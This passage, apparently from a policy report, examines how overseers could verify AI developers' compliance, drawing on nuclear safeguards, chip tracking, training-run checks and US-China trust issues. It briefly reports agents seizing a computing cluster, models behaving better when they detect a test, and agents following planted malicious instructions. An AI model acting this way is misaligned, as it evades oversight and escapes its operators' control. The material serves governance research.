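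Even with a right to publish, an evaluator may talk itself out of including some findings, as METR admitted doing with some unflattering claims. Overseers can also protect disagreement among their own staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees to record a dissenting professional opinion and get an answer. A similar procedure at the FAA would at least have made it harder for managers to overrule engineers quietly.

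Having rival evaluators may help or harm oversight, depending on who picks them. Suppose each of five groups has a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous model, independently of the others. A developer that can try all five and publish the best result has an 83% chance of getting a favourable report. If a third party assigns two of the groups and both must publish, the chance that both clear the model is 9%. In practice, evaluators share methods and mistakes, so the 9% figure would be higher.

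None of these measures stops a company from defining the problem. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and providing funding that does not come from industry. Public-interest groups that take part in the process could also ask about risks missing from the company's list. Birhane and colleagues point to tobacco control, where reformers want binding rules on every contact between officials and the industry. AI overseers could reasonably publish a record of their meetings, but they couldn't restrict contact as tightly because, unlike health ministries studying smoking, they need the companies' help to identify the harms.

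### Hostile regulators need the company too

An overseer that broke off friendly relations with developers would still depend on them for information. Wei and colleagues themselves regard some industry participation as inevitable and useful, particularly where officials lack technical knowledge. If the FAA had done all its delegated work on the 737 MAX itself, most of the data would still have come from Boeing. After the plane's two crashes, the agency's acting administrator told Congress that taking on all delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

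Even a tough regulator can receive false data. In 2020, Japan's new nuclear regulator discovered that the owner of the Tsuruga plant had rewritten descriptions of rock samples that were relevant to whether a fault at the site was active. The regulator had not drilled the samples itself, but it noticed the changes because the new descriptions differed from those the company had submitted earlier.

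## Could inspectors catch a developer that cheats?

An inspector who compares documents can catch lies about what a company has declared, as Japan's nuclear regulator did at Tsuruga. Finding something the company never mentioned takes different methods, as the IAEA learned in Iraq.

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the material at Iraq's declared nuclear sites every year, but a large weapons programme went "virtually undetected" (Congressional Research Service, 2017). *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch, 2004) describes how some of the work went on at the Tuwaitha research centre, almost next door to a reactor that the inspectors visited. Before the war, experts thought Iraq needed at least four or five years to make enough material for a bomb. Afterwards the IAEA's David Kay told the US Senate that Iraq had been only 12 to 18 months away.

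The inspectors had done their job, which was to confirm that declared material stayed in peaceful use. The agency could demand a "special inspection" of other places but had hardly ever done so. According to Australia's foreign ministry, the people who designed the system in the early 1970s assumed that few states could afford a separate set of secret nuclear plants, and that such plants would be easy to spot.

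### Accountants and detectives

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their existing agreements. It was in force in 141 states by March 2023, according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol* web page. Besides declaring its nuclear material, a state that joins must describe every building on a nuclear site, report on its uranium mines, and list factories that make parts for enrichment plants, even if those factories never handle uranium.

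Inspectors may then check whether the declaration is complete as well as correct. They can enter the other buildings on a nuclear site and take swabs at places the state never declared. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for an undeclared location, but as little as two hours for some visits to declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

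Hirsch describes the Protocol as an effort to turn accountants into detectives, but inspectors still need some indication of where to look. Under the Protocol, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings near the Tuwaitha reactor, and inspectors could have asked to enter them. But they would have had no reason to visit a plant elsewhere in the country that nobody had told them about. Hirsch concludes that the Protocol makes a secret programme more expensive and more likely to be caught, but does not rule one out. The drafters called the new visits "complementary access" because "special inspection" sounded like an accusation.

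An AI overseer would have to ask the same two questions, whether a developer's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A developer can produce records to show that a declared training run took place, but it is much harder to show that no other run did. Harack and colleagues suggest tracking how advanced chips are used. The world has a finite number of them, so every chip whose work inspectors can account for leaves fewer that could be used for an undeclared run.

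### Seven ways to check

Three long reports assess the methods. Mauricio Baker of the research institute RAND and four colleagues wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six largely independent layers of verification, three of them technical and three relying on people. Aaron Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, and Lisa Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The third is the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. Between them they cover seven main methods:

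| Method | Claim it can test | What the developer must provide | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | The declared chips are where their owner says | A register and access to the chips | Possible military targets | Inspectors could start now, but chips that report their own location need better security |
| Recording computations | The chips did only the declared work | Chips with built-in records, or room for outside sensors | Code, data and models, if the protection fails | Months to years away |
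| Re-running samples | A declared training run happened as described | Code, training data and saved copies of the model | The developer's most valuable secrets | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
| Inspecting sites | A building holds what its owner declared | Entry, plans and escorts | Whatever an inspector sees and remembers | Ready, if governments agree |
| Interviewing staff | Almost any claim | Time with employees | Trade secrets | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
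| Protecting whistleblowers | Almost any claim | Freedom for staff to read declarations and talk to the overseer | Trade secrets | Ready, but of unknown reliability |
| National intelligence | Almost any claim, including that no hidden site exists | Nothing | The agencies' own sources | In use, but hard for other countries to check |

**Counting and locating chips.** Inspectors visit a data centre, compare its chips with the register and leave cameras behind to check that the chips stay there. A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers at known positions. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip whose answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show the overseer roughly where the chip is without revealing a location precise enough for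 a rival to target in an air strike.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for AI agreements and reach a similar view of the supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An overseer could therefore count new chips as they leave the factory, but the millions already sold are harder to trace.

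**Recording computations.** A developer won't let a rival government read its training data, but it can commit to that data without revealing it. Each time the developer finishes a stage of its work, trusted hardware calculates a short code, or fingerprint, from the files. The overseer keeps the fingerprint, which reveals nothing about their contents. If the overseer later has grounds to examine that stage, the developer cannot substitute different files, because their fingerprint would not match.

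The trusted hardware could be part of the AI chip or a separate device attached to it. Baker and colleagues think built-in features would give the clearest view of what a chip did, but such features have a poor security record: in 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's. Flaws in a chip's design are also hard to fix after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices could be simpler and would fit chips already in use. But they are less precise because they must infer a chip's work from outside, by sampling its data traffic or measuring its power use.

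Inspectors need precise measurements if the training limit is low. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the declared jobs account for 95% of that, 360,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which by their figures takes only about 280,000 chip-hours. Inspectors with a 5% margin of error could not enforce that limit even at this one site. Proposals led by Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher, and the same error would hardly matter at that limit.

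Power meters may also show what kind of work the chips are doing, since training tends to draw power in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a detector for this rhythm and considers how well it would work against an operator who tried to hide the training. All its tests use simulated data, because real measurements were not available. Harack and colleagues caution that it is hard to classify a chip's work reliably even when nobody is disguising it.

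To check a declared training run, an overseer can repeat parts of it. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals. The overseer picks some intervals at random, starts each one from the copy saved at its beginning, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, a check of 60 would include at least one false interval about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. Baker and colleagues warn that re-running alone may not expose every false record, so the overseer would need other tests.

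To run this check, the overseer needs the developer's code, data and models, which are also what a thief would want. The usual proposal is a neutral data centre that both sides guard and that releases only the result of the check. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues rely more heavily on such a centre but admit that it is not yet clear anyone can build one.

Something similar already exists for less sensitive work. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without any of them seeing the others' data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that keeps data secret while a program works on it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use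 this approach at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

**Inspecting sites.** Visits need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that generous physical access could often replace tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors who saw a data centre's plans and visited during construction could also check that it had no hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker and colleagues treat inspections only as a supplement to their six layers, partly because inspectors can't search for an undeclared site without some idea of where to look. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools. She rates the feasibility of detailed hardware inventories as low for now, because no central body has the power to demand them.

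**Interviews and whistleblowers.** A large AI project has many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Interviewers could ask many of them the same narrow, agreed questions and look for inconsistent answers. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because they could be abused.

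A whistleblower scheme works best if staff can see what their employer has told the overseer, because an engineer cannot report a false declaration she has never read. Regular private meetings would let her speak without drawing attention to herself by requesting one. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret superintelligence project may fear it themselves, which would give them a reason to talk.

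The three reports disagree most about how much to rely on people to reveal violations. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower schemes to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues would use the methods alongside technical checks but doubt that the methods alone can support an agreement.

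Automation strengthens the sceptics' case. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that somebody reports it is 95%. If AI takes over most of the work and only 20 people remain, that chance falls to 18%.

### How soon the technical tools could be ready

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about hardware. They think engineers might design, build and install separate monitoring devices in as little as several months of focused work. A crash programme covering a few important data centres might take about a year, and a more robust system one to three years. Scher and Thiergart think that one kind of secure monitoring device could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research. Baker and colleagues give no overall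 date and warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

These forecasts are partly about different things. Building a device that works when everyone follows the rules is much easier than showing that it still works when a chip maker, a cloud company and a government are all trying to fool it. The second task needs skilled people to spend months attacking the device, and they can't start until somebody has built it. The forecasts also depend on money and political will, so the tools shouldn't necessarily exist by now just because Harack and colleagues published their forecast in 2025.

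### Sites that nobody has declared

Intelligence agencies can look for a hidden site without its owner's help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START explicitly authorised countries to use their own surveillance. Agencies can also pass evidence to an international overseer. Baker and colleagues observe that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. But a government that won't reveal how it got such evidence may struggle to convince others.

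Inspectors can do some of their searching in public sources, without spies. Twice a day, an IAEA database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear work, and the agency's analysts check the entries. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database about AI without anyone's permission, and gives this her highest feasibility rating. It would help an overseer notice when a company's declaration did not match what the company had told its investors.

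Satellites can find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that recognises data centres. It found every one in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need, but missed the smaller ones. They conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if the owner isn't hiding them, but they cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They base the lower figure on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

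Whether this is good enough depends on the training limit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s would pass their limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10²⁷. An overseer would have plenty of time to find the site under the higher limit, but a run that broke the lower one could be over before an analyst had looked at the pictures.

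A high limit would not stay useful for long. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely to hold indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

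Counting the world's AI chips gives a rough upper limit on how many a developer could hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Small companies may be using many of these for ordinary work, but nobody can show that this is true of all of them.

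### How the chances add up

Since no single method is reliable, all three reports recommend using several. Suppose interviews have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, power records also have a 30% chance, and an intelligence agency has a 40% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.29,

so the overseer has about a 71% chance of catching it. For a developer that could gain $2 billion by cheating, this is more than enough to deter if the penalty is $8 billion, but not if it is $600 million, which requires a 77% chance.

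The real figure will be lower if the methods share a weakness. In Iraq, the IAEA used material accounts, seals and visits, but all three applied only to declared sites, so they failed together.

To see how much this matters, suppose that one time in four a violation escapes all three methods for the same reason, such as a false assumption about where to look. If their average success rates are still 30%, 30% and 40%, they must do better the rest of the time, with rates of 40%, 40% and about 53%. The combined chance is then

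0.75 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.47) ≈ 62%.

If the shared weakness applies half the time, the combined chance falls to 48%, only a little higher than the intelligence agency's chance alone.

Layers can also strengthen one another. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone who tampers with monitoring equipment will probably need accomplices, who may reveal it. Similarly, the IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and what outside sources suggest, so a false statement has to be consistent with evidence that the state doesn't control.

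Extra layers are of little use if they all cover the same part of the problem. If an overseer has a 90% chance of catching a violation at a declared data centre but only a 20% chance at a hidden one, a developer that knows this will cheat at the hidden one. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a system by its weakest part. This overseer should spend its next million dollars looking for hidden sites, even if better sensors at declared ones would be easier to buy.

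More checks also mean more false alarms. If three methods each have a 5% chance per year of wrongly flagging an honest data centre, about 14% of honest centres will get at least one false alarm each year, or about 57 out of 400. An overseer that treated the owners of all these centres as cheats would soon lose their cooperation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation and, if doubts remain, a temporary pause in the work.

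### The first pilots

Two companies are now testing parts of this technology on real hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and recomputes some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has put measuring equipment on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster and is letting a government-funded team try to defeat it. Amodo describes both projects in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post responding to July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement.

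The post includes no results from either project. Lucid's project may be more informative because the attacking team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. A company testing its own product could more easily choose weak attacks or leave successful ones unreported.

Amodo and Lucid stand to win business if governments adopt verification, so their confidence that it is possible is weak evidence. A published report that a skilled team had spent months attacking the equipment and failed would be much stronger evidence. Even that result might not apply to the systems that concern Baker and colleagues, which use thousands of chips, because Amodo's pilot covers a single rack.

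### What a perfect record would leave open

If all seven methods worked perfectly, an overseer would know how much computing each developer had done, where, and whether it was used to train a model or run one. The overseer could also confirm which code and data went into a model, and that the model in use was the one that had passed a particular test. Amodo lists claims like these as examples of what its tools might one day prove.

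Proving that a developer followed the rules does not prove that its model is safe, a distinction Baker and colleagues draw. An overseer might establish beyond doubt that a developer used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, or that its model scored below 20% on a test of weapons knowledge, and still not know whether a model that met those rules could cause a disaster. Scher and Thiergart describe the same limit. Secure hardware can prove that the right model was tested, but the science of testing is immature, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

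In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI was testing its own models on its own computers, and a perfect record would have shown just that. The record might have helped later, when the agents took over one of the company's computing clusters, because those chips would have been doing undeclared work. But to predict what the agents were likely to do, the overseer would have needed people who could read the transcripts and understand the training.

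### Who has to install the equipment

Most of these tools cannot work without the developer's help. The strictest version of outside monitoring could need a sensor for every chip, or millions of devices in buildings that developers and cloud companies control. Their engineers would have to explain what normal work looks like so that the overseer could recognise departures from it. The overseer can re-run a training run only if the developer has saved the right files in the right format. Features built into the chips would need help from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Even a whistleblower scheme needs the employer's cooperation if staff are to read the company's declarations and meet the overseer regularly.

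Intelligence agencies can act alone, but Harack and colleagues think spying and hacking are unlikely to give a government reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival's data centres compute. Even an overseer that wanted to trust nobody would therefore have to start by asking developers for help.

Developers who help design the checks will also learn their weaknesses. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which both sides examine and agree on the design of the devices, so that neither suspects a hidden function, while the overseer keeps some of its tests secret. The overseer could also hire people with no stake in any developer to attack the finished system.

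Rival governments have tested verification methods together before. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare their methods of checking a limit on the size of tests. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model. An AI developer could start much smaller by running a few known jobs on a metered rack and publishing the readings. This would provide real measurements, which the simulated tests of power monitoring lacked.

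## Why a developer trusted by its own government may be distrusted abroad

When a developer lets its own government's engineers in, that government can oversee it more easily. The same access may make a rival government trust the developer less, because the developer and its government can now keep a secret together.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. If the company keeps its distance from its government, officials hear about half of such flaws, and they warn the rival about 40% of the ones they hear of. The chance of a flaw that the home government doesn't know about is 5%. The chance of one that the rival doesn't know about is

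10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 8%.

Now the company gives its home government's officials access, and they hear about 90% of flaws. The home government's figure drops to 1%. If officials pass on 40% of what they hear, the rival's figure also drops, to 6.4%. But they may have started to think of the company's models as military assets and pass on only 10%. The rival's figure is then 9.1%, which is worse than before. The rival benefits only if officials share more than about 22% of what they learn, and it can't see whether they do.

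Governments have good reason to worry about this. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries. They rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages.

### Who gets to test American models

CAISI, the American testing institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and MeriTalk reports that by then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The developers give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

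The American government gets early use of powerful hacking models with their safety filters turned down. This makes sense to Washington, since a filter can hide what a model is able to do. But the government uses the models in rooms that no outsider can enter, so an official in Beijing can't tell whether it is measuring a danger or trying out a weapon. A third country's view depends on whether it has its own testing institute. Britain has one, which tests some of the same models, but most countries have to accept whatever Washington and the companies decide.

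CAISI also tests Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI is part of his department, which also promotes American exports, so the Chinese government could reasonably object to CAISI as an evaluator even if all its measurements were correct.

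However, anyone can repeat the measurements, because DeepSeek lets the public download its models. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) describes one such check by Cognition, an American company, which tried to reproduce an earlier finding that trigger words made a Chinese model behave differently. Cognition found no statistically meaningful difference in newer models or in its own tool, which it had built on a Chinese system. It has a commercial interest in that result, but a sceptic can rerun the test, which nobody in Beijing can do with an unreleased American model.

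### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can be close to one part of its government and on bad terms with another. In 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it more often gives to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *Illegal and baseless*, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on such uses.

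The courts disagreed about the label. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the label was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, deciding a separate challenge, upheld the label. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The appeals court's central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations (Eastman, 2026, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*).

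The Pentagon objected to conditions that Anthropic had stated openly. So a government can come to suspect a developer that has hidden nothing, just because it won't do what the government wants.

The case gives Beijing some evidence that Anthropic is not an arm of the American military. A long lawsuit against a major customer is expensive, which makes it more convincing than a press release. But the case also shows that refusal has consequences, and a Chinese analyst might assume that developers still in favour with the Pentagon accepted uses that Anthropic rejected. Anthropic is also not neutral between the United States and China. It has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services since September 2025 and supports tighter controls on chip exports to China.

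Foreign governments mostly worry about depending on companies that Washington can punish or restrict. The title of Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) is a fair summary of this worry. They also worry about their data, and EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* reports that the Secretary of State has told American diplomats to push back against these concerns.

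### The encryption findings of December 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it was sharing some of its most sensitive research with the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

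Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a cut-down version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, which probably explains the difference.

American officials presented the December episode as a success for partnership. Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies and leads the administration's AI task force, called cooperation with the companies essential to America's commercial leadership and national security (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). But *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked the labs to pause this line of research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether they all complied. The Brussels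 Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that both firms kept testing.

VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and broadly approves of it. A foreign government reading his article would learn that the published testing agreements describe only part of the relationship between developers and the US government.

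Chinese newspapers reported the NSA's first public warning within a day. The Beijing Daily's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (北京日报, 2026) led with the threat to widely used encryption. The business outlet Caixin's *美政府吁加快部署抗量子密码技术以对抗AI 八家科技公司表态支持* (财新网, 2026) emphasized the eight technology companies that backed the warning.

A Chinese intelligence officer would probably ask what the NSA did with the findings in the months before its public warning on 2 December. The agency would have kept the methods secret whether it wanted to protect everyone until they had upgraded their systems or to read foreign messages. The warning favours the first explanation, since a spy agency would not normally tell the world to fix a weakness it could exploit. But the findings had stayed secret for months, and the NSA aimed its detailed guidance mainly at the US government's own most sensitive systems (Matishak and Martin,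 2026, *Feds*).

The new post-quantum standards come from NIST, and foreign cryptographers have a reason to be wary of it. NIST once approved a random-number generator in which the NSA appears to have planted a weakness, and withdrew it in 2014 after Edward Snowden's leaks. Foreign cryptographers don't have to rely on NIST's assurances about the new standards, because NIST chose them in an open competition, Europeans designed several of the winners, and anyone may try to break them.

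Being American allies does not seem to have helped EU governments much. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes them trying to assess the cybersecurity danger and calm the public without reliable information from Washington. They had been in the same position in the spring, when Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could find software flaws. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expects Europe to get the most important information late and wonders whether anyone will ever publish the algorithms.

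Western governments have long made a similar complaint about China. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. That November, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for not informing it promptly. Microsoft later suggested that Chinese state hackers were probably benefiting from the reporting rule. Both governments expect to be told early, but Chinese law requires it, while Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have come forward voluntarily. That difference is real, but it would be hard to prove to someone in Beijing who has read about a secret regulatory regime.

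### Dong Ting's argument for proof before trust

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI governance should start with verification, just as the Cold War powers verified each other's weapons because they did not trust each other. Dong disagrees with diplomats, who often suggest rebuilding trust before cooperating.

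In her account, Beijing and Washington raise objections that harden each other's positions. Beijing objects that a system for evaluating American companies' closed models can't be separated from those companies' interests, since American institutions write most of the standards and access to a model like Mythos depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. Washington objects that an open pledge to be safe, however sincere, offers little reassurance without outside checks.

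Dong proposes that third parties use repeatable tests to check models before release for abilities such as writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, systems would record which model ran and what it did, in a form that nobody could alter unnoticed. Cryptography would let outsiders confirm the records without seeing the model. She acknowledges that governments will still argue over where to draw red lines and where the test questions come from, and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. She therefore wants checks that are continuous, independent, jointly designed and at least as adversarial as those in arms control.

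History partly supports Dong. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests in 1974, but it came into force only in 1990, two years after their scientists measured explosions at each other's sites. But the two leaders had to agree to let the scientists in, so some political goodwill came before the measurements. Dong is also much more specific about how American companies use safety against their commercial rivals than about what the Chinese state knows of its own developers' unreleased models, which is what the US government would most like to verify.

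Other Chinese specialists share parts of Dong's view. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues in an East View Press article that the abuse of "security" undermines trust in technology cooperation. Dong's colleagues at Tsinghua are more conciliatory. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments let more than two years pass without an official AI dialogue. Sun Chenghao, writing for CISS, the Tsinghua centre where Dong also works, concedes that talks about AI and nuclear weapons are even harder because verification is difficult. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told Pekingnology that China is now among the leaders in AI and has a responsibility to explore the way forward.

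Chinese developers have made promises as well. In Seoul in 2024, Zhipu AI signed the same international safety commitments as OpenAI and Google. Several leading Chinese companies have signed voluntary domestic commitments drawn up by a think tank under the industry ministry. An American official would probably take the ministry's involvement as a sign that the companies answer to the state, and a Chinese official could think the same of CAISI's agreements.

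### Safety work that rivals can share

Twenty-two researchers, mostly at Western institutions, have worked out which kinds of joint research would be least dangerous. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, apply three main criteria:

- **Capability gain.** Would the work make AI more powerful, especially the rival's? Training models on human feedback made them better behaved, but it also made them more useful.
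- **Leakage.** Would it reveal secrets? To study how AI might attack a power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
- **Opportunity for harm.** Could a partner plant a hidden flaw in something that both sides will use?

Research on verification does fairly well on all three. A verifier mostly confirms a claim that both sides already know about, such as how much computing a training run used, whereas an evaluator may discover something new and dangerous. The Open Skies Treaty worked on the same principle as verification. It let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, so the host knew in advance how much the visitors would see.

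Sensitive information could still leak. Engineers who design monitoring for an AI chip may need to know a lot about how the chip works, and inspectors in a data centre may notice its security systems. A partner could also build a backdoor into the monitoring tools so that it could fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

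Shared protocols are the other promising area. Two governments could use what both already know to agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on general standards for protecting a model from theft. The political risk is that states and companies have long used international standards to favour their own industries, so a standard that starts out scientific can become a tool of trade policy. Dong makes a similar complaint about American safety terms.

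Bucknall and colleagues rate shared evaluations and shared infrastructure as harder, though not hopeless. This matters for the current talks because the US Treasury Secretary expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models. They could probably share general testing software safely, as other countries' institutes already do. Sharing test questions about bioweapons or code-breaking would be riskier, because a good question can show a rival what to look for. American testers do have a Chinese body to talk to, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that its founders set it up as China's counterpart to the Western institutes.

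The study compares risks and leaves others to assess the benefits. Low-risk work can also have little value. For example, two governments could spend years agreeing on a definition of "incident" without learning anything about each other's models.

### Three ways to inspect across a border

Suppose an American developer has an unreleased model that can find weaknesses in widely used encryption, and China wants to know whether it exists. The answer depends on who inspects:

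| | Each state vouches for its own developers | Rivals inspect one another | A neutral body inspects everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secrets | The home government | The rival's inspectors, within limits that the host sets | International staff, and any government that recruits them as spies |
| Who can block a finding | The home government, without telling anyone | The host, by refusing entry; the inspecting government, by keeping quiet | The body's governing council, or a powerful member |
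| What dominates | Partnership at home, and suspicion abroad | Suspicion | Suspicion about declarations, with room for partnership on research |

When a regulator certifies an aircraft built in its own country, regulators abroad normally accept much of its work. That arrangement broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, while the FAA was still defending it. The FAA grounded it two days later, and European regulators carried out their own review before letting it fly again. The two crashes had given foreign regulators evidence that did not depend on the FAA. A code-breaking model may leave no such evidence, and China would then have only the US government's assurance that the model did not exist.

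Mutual inspection would give China more assurance, but the American developer might find the disclosure unacceptable. Managed access could hide how the model works, but an inspector who confirmed that it could break a cipher would still show her government that this is possible and worth attempting.

Brazil and Argentina were rivals that had each run nuclear programmes outside international safeguards. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, and inspectors from each country have checked the other's plants ever since. Neither had a large lead to protect, though, and the IAEA also inspects both. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing alone would leave everyone else relying on them. If both found it convenient to keep a code-breaking method, each might stay quiet about the other's, leaving Preneel no better informed than he is now.

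A neutral body would serve third countries best, but only if it stayed neutral. In the 1990s, American intelligence used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which had complained about spies throughout. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, and a tribunal later found his dismissal unlawful. The choice of host city would also cause trouble. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to host it in Shanghai, which Washington was unlikely to welcome.

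The rule for publishing may matter as much as the inspectors' passports. Suppose a team has an American, a Chinese and a Brazilian member, and each has a 30% chance of wanting to suppress a true finding, independently of the others. If all three must sign, the chance that somebody blocks it is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

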